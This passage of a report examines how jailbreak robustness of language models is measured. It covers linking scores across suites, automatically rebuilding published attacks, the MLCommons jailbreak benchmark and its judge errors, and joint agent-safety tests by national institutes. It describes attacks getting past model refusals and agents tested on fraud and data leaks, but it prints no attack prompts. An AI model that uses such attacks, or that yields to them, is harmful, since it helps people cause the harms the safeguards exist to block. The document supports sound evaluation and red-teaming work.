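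The link is only as precise as the results on the shared requests. With 100 shared requests, the 95 per cent interval for B's rate on the old suite runs from about 21 to 48 per cent. With 400, it runs from about 27 to 40 per cent. These intervals treat the two models' results as independent and ignore the uncertainty in A's overall score. Errors also build up with each link, so after four equally precise links the standard error of the combined change in log odds is twice that of a single link.

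Linking also assumes that models haven't improved more on the shared requests than on the rest. This may well be wrong, because the shared requests have been public the longest. If B's developer has trained it to refuse them, the calculation will overstate how robust B is to the other requests. Keeping the shared requests private reduces this risk, but then outsiders can't repeat the test.

If the old model is still available, the evaluator can run it on the new suite. This is always possible with open-weight models, so it makes sense to include two or three of them in every round as reference models. If the models' settings stay fixed, any change in their scores beyond chance must come from the test. Each reference model adds one full run.

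A few reference models can't show how every other model would respond to a new attack. The attack that succeeded on 94 per cent of requests with GPT-5.1 never succeeded with gpt-oss-120b. Linking should therefore work better when the requests change than when the attacks do.

Epoch AI's capability index combines test results on a larger scale, although not every model has been run on every test. To keep the scores stable, Epoch scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. A similar index for safety would also need enough tests shared between models, which is difficult to arrange if each laboratory uses its own attacks and judge.

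### Rebuilding published attacks automatically

To keep a rolling suite current, engineers usually have to read each new paper, write code for the attack, and check it against the published results. Fang and colleagues automated most of this. One AI model plans the code from the paper, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the plan and asks for corrections. If the finished attack's success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another AI agent looks for the cause and revises the code once. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack. So far it covers only text attacks that don't need a model's gradients.

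Across the 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this figure overstates the system's accuracy because results that were too high cancel out results that were too low. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 5.7 points. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and six were off by more than ten points. Sampling error probably explains some of these differences, but not all of them.

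The procedure also favours high results, because only a low one leads to the extra revision. Those revisions raised the overall average by nearly two points, according to figures from Fang and colleagues. They attribute the largest overshoot partly to better handling of failed attempts, including more effective retries. This may make the attack more useful in a suite, but a rate 20 points above the original isn't a close reproduction.

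Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the system had access to the official code. For five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3 per cent with the code and 66.5 per cent with only the paper. The original studies averaged 77.0 per cent. For one of the five, the code added 49 percentage points. Among all 30 attacks, the 22 with official code averaged about two points above their published rates, and the eight without it averaged more than four points below.

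Fang and colleagues plan to add versioned releases, with tests to keep results comparable over time. For now, the system is better at keeping a test suite current than at producing results that can be compared with earlier ones. They also acknowledge that automation could make known attacks easier to misuse.

When a rebuilt attack fails on a new model, the cause may be better safeguards or a fault in the rebuilt code. Evaluators can check for faults by first running the attack on the model used in the original paper, as Fang and colleagues did, but only while the provider still offers that model.

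## Agreeing on a common test

Laboratories would have less need to rebuild each other's attacks if they all ran the same attacks on the same requests and scored the answers by the same rule. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains shared AI benchmarks, published such a test in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was built and reports results for eight open-weight systems.

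### How the MLCommons test works

The benchmark builds on AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety test, which has more than 24,000 plainly worded requests in each supported language. AILuminate also supplies a written definition of an unsafe answer. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on legitimisation, which is how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and on enablement, which is how much it helps somebody carry out that behaviour. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so a model that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it still fails.

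To choose the requests, Maple and colleagues ran AILuminate's roughly 12,000 public requests on 12 systems. They kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. From these, they took the 75 in each category that the most systems had answered safely, and two people picked the 24 clearest from each 75. This gave 264 requests across eleven categories of harm. They left out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice, because it only requires a disclaimer.

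They then applied twelve published attacks, each of which uses a single message. They dropped one from the analysis because the judge could not assess its answers properly, so the results cover eleven. Every system answers the requests both with and without an attack, and the difference is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = S₀ − S₁,

where S₀ is the share of safe answers without an attack and S₁ the share with one. If two systems both give 20 per cent unsafe answers under attack, but one gave 2 per cent beforehand and the other 18, their gaps are 18 points and 2 points. The attacks did much more damage to the first system, although the two are now equally unsafe.

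### What the first run found

The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe with attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
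| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The two categories with the fewest unsafe answers before the attacks had the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues explain that where systems refuse most plain requests, an attack has more refusals to get past. But some of these starting figures are based on very few unsafe answers. For violent crimes, eight systems answered 24 requests each, so the starting figure of 1.56 per cent is three unsafe answers out of 192.

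The gap also varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which means the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning the judge rated them safer under attack than without one.

A system might give a harmless answer because it doesn't understand a disguised request. The judge might miss the harm in an oddly formatted answer. Or the system might recognise the style of an attack and refuse regardless of the content. Only the last of these is a defence, and it would also block harmless requests written in the same style. The results don't show which explanation is correct. Applying the attacks to harmless requests would help, and Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

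The contrast between small and large systems is tentative too. The dividing line is 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B counted as large. Counting it as small would have lowered the small systems' average to below 16 points, because its gap was negative.

The average gap was 19.8 points in v0.5, an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

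### How the obstacles shaped the test

MLCommons left closed models out of its benchmark because sending prompts to them would have meant giving up control over who stored the prompts, and because the providers' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore has no results for the closed models that many people use. Some providers have agreed not to keep external evaluators' queries, so the storage problem is negotiable. Maple and colleagues defer closed models to later versions, but don't include them in their plans for version 1.1.

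Open weights did not guarantee a stable set of systems either. MLCommons selected ten open-weight systems by a fixed rule based on monthly downloads and availability from the hosting company Together AI. Two dropped out of the set when Together AI changed its offering shortly afterwards. MLCommons could presumably have run those two on rented hardware, but with more cost and effort.

One of the tested systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate the prompts for one attack, an overlap that the rules were meant to prevent. Maple and colleagues calculate that leaving out that attack would not change the system's grade. However, they had also used Qwen as one of three models for choosing the most effective settings of every attack, which may have put it at a further disadvantage.

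MLCommons published no results for individual systems in each category, partly because the number of requests was small. A system that gives no unsafe answers to 24 requests could still give them about 12 per cent of the time. Maple and colleagues decided to release these sensitive figures only with margins of error, and any margin they could calculate now would not account for the judge's mistakes.

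The judge made many mistakes. It passed 16.4 per cent of the answers that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9 per cent of those they had labelled safe. The human labels also need more work. Nine people labelled the same 40 answers, and the reliability of their labels was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement. A single person labelled the other 819 answers.

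The false-alarm rate of 37.9 per cent can't apply to the main run, where the judge flagged 11 per cent of the plain answers and 19 per cent of the attacked ones. A judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9 per cent of any collection. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge because they all came from attacks, and they may have included fewer plain refusals.

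Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. They also can't tell how much of the Resilience Gap comes from the judge's errors. If the judge raised false alarms about eight percentage points more often on answers given under attack than on plain ones, that alone could produce the average gap. Hand-labelling a random sample of answers from both halves of the main run would show whether this happened. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans a new judge and a larger set of labels checked by several people.

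### Publishing the test or keeping it secret

JailbreakBench is public, which makes its results easier to repeat but also lets developers train on it. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks on one collection of requests looks more robust when tested on the same collection or a similar one. Attackers can also use published prompts, especially against open-weight models.

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, the judge's error rates, average results for each category, and a grade and Resilience Gap for each system. It withholds the attack prompts and code, and doesn't reveal which attacks it used. It keeps the judge's models and instructions secret so that developers can't train systems to score well with that judge specifically.

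The secrecy is only partial, because the 264 requests come from AILuminate's public set and the attacks come from earlier papers and other known sources. A developer could train on all the public requests and well-known attacks without knowing which ones MLCommons chose. Future versions will draw on AILuminate's private requests.

As a compromise, MLCommons lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers check the full evidence for faulty code, wrong labels and mistakes in the analysis. Because the tested systems have open weights, a reviewer with the prompts could also rerun the benchmark on the same models, which would be a stronger check than most papers receive from peer reviewers.

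But MLCommons decides who gets access. So far, the only such review that Maple and colleagues mention is by a member organisation, which examined the attack code. Maple's co-authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two of the eight tested systems are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but review from outside the consortium would make them more convincing. Controlled review also does little to help a researcher with a new attack, who needs to run it on the same requests and have the same judge score it.

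Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new held-out sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. A benchmark could then publish each old set once a new one had replaced it, so that outsiders could check past results in full. The delay would keep the current test out of training data, but the old attack prompts could still do harm once published.

The most dangerous material may need to stay restricted permanently. Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and judge each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across systems. Child-safety experts advised them that more detailed results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish those once it can give margins of error. A single secrecy rule for the whole benchmark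 would therefore be too strict for some types of harm or too loose for others.

### Joint tests by government institutes

National AI safety institutes have run three joint tests through the network now called NAAIMES. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. It appears to be the exercise in which the three institutes got different GSM8K scores from the same model. The second, in February 2025, was about testing in different languages.

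The third exercise covered agents, and the network published its first results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. In one part, institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. They prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and the institutes checked the results by hand in the languages they knew. Two other models also judged every run.

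The larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent. The judge models' verdicts on whether an agent had passed often differed from the human verdicts, on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other.

The report gives several causes of disagreement between the judges and the human labellers. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. People recognised the request as malicious, but the judges treated it as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass. The human labellers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing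 the name. Some preferred to mark difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others gave a verdict anyway.

Even the overall pass rate was hard to interpret, because refusing counted as a pass on malicious tasks and a failure on harmless ones. France's institute concluded that testers should report the two kinds of task separately. Canada's institute found that agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since their tools also failed more often in that language.

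With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be chance. Small discrepancies also remained in the analysis. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in Canada's section but 60 per cent in France's, with no explanation in either.

In the other part of the exercise, the teams came closer to running the same evaluation, although it measured hacking ability rather than safety. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 tasks from two capability benchmarks. They first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each team varied different settings.

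Changing the agents' instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, but more randomness in the choice of words significantly lowered one model's success rate. The report identifies this model as Model E in its detailed analysis but as Model F in its conclusions. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

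Seah and colleagues don't report separate baseline scores for the three teams, so readers can see which settings matter but not how closely the institutes reproduced each other's numbers. In a future exercise, each team could run the whole test independently and publish its score before seeing the others'. Repeating this after the teams had agreed on every setting would show how much of the disagreement a written standard can remove.

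### What current guidance fixes

The institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned some of this experience into guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2. The table compares both documents with two others and with the AILuminate scoring standard.

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves to the tester |
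|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | General principles: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled cost | How to balance the three |
| NAAIMES guidance | The same scoring for every model, separate data for tuning and final results, full logs, a check of the judge against people | Which test, how many requests and attempts, and everything specific to attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42119, part 8 | Apparently not settled yet | Most decisions for now |
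| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How to achieve and demonstrate them |
| AILuminate standard | What counts as an unsafe answer | Which requests and attacks to use |

Under the NAAIMES guidance, answers should always be scored the same way for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. Attacks raise the same problem. MLCommons doesn't adapt its attacks to each system, which makes the systems easier to compare but doesn't show how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

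The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the test items to tune the evaluation and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. This prevents evaluators from choosing the settings that happen to work best on the final questions. But with a collection the size of MLCommons', it would leave 53 to 79 requests for the final result. A measured rate of 50 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 11 to 13 percentage points either way. The guidance acknowledges that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. It doesn't specify which steps evaluators should prioritise when they can't do all of them.

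ISO/IEC 42119 is an international series of standards on testing AI systems. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons has contributed to a joint proposal on responsible disclosure for part 8 and will contribute further, so that part may still change. Part 8 could help settle who may see a withheld test, which matters for any benchmark that keeps its attacks secret.

The EU Code has the most force of these documents because it is linked to the AI Act. According to the NAAIMES guidance, the Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (sound conclusions about the test itself), external validity (relevance to real conditions) and reproducibility. Two companies could both meet these requirements while using different requests, attack budgets and judges. Each result might be repeatable, but a regulator couldn't use them to tell which model was safer.

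### Whether research needs a common standard

Machine learning has made a lot of progress with noisy measurements, which is a reasonable argument against spending years on a standard. Suppose that two attacks have true success rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. The difference will be statistically significant only about 30 per cent of the time, but the better attack will score higher about nine times in ten. Researchers who keep whichever attack scores higher will therefore usually keep the better one, and they can do so quickly and cheaply.

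The winning scores are less reliable. If 20 groups each test an equally good attack on 100 requests, and the true success rate is 50 per cent, the highest score will average about 59 per cent. Researchers who publish only the best result will overstate what the attack can do, and the next group will have trouble reproducing that result.

Repetition reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every study makes. In the experiment described earlier, keyword matching ranked the translation attack first of eight, although many of the answers only translated the request. Ten more studies with the same scoring method would have wrongly ranked it first again. Beyer and colleagues also point out that faulty evaluations partly explain why research on image classifiers made so little progress against attacks. The problem of jailbreaks is more like that case than like the general success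 of machine learning.

A fairly loose standard may be enough for choosing between research ideas. It would test each idea with the same requests, attack budget and judge, and check that the judge doesn't favour any of them. Release decisions also depend on the failure rate itself, so they need a stricter standard.

MLCommons grades most systems by dividing their rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system. Maple and colleagues argue that this corrects for errors common to all systems. If the judge makes the same errors on every system, dividing preserves the systems' order but can still change their grades. Suppose the judge flags 84 per cent of unsafe answers and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the reference system's true rate is 5 per cent and another system's is 20, the measured rates will be about 14 and 25. The second system's true rate is four times the reference system's, which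 would earn it "Poor", but its measured rate is only 1.8 times as high, which earns it "Fair". A company that required a rate below 10 per cent for release would also wrongly reject the reference system.

The top grade, "Excellent", is an absolute standard of at most 0.1 per cent unsafe answers. A system that gives no unsafe answers to the 264 plain requests could still have an unsafe rate as high as about 1.1 per cent. Confirming the top grade would take about 3,000 requests without an unsafe answer, and a judge that almost never marks a safe answer as unsafe.

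An audit has similar requirements because it checks a specific claim. If a company says that its system gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of requests under attack, an auditor has to know which requests and attacks it means, how many attempts each attack gets, and how often the judge is wrong. Otherwise the auditor could get 5 per cent with a different number of attempts and a different judge, and nobody could say whether the company's claim was false. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark isn't precise enough for this, and Maple and colleagues themselves warn readers not to treat its absolute rates as precise estimates.
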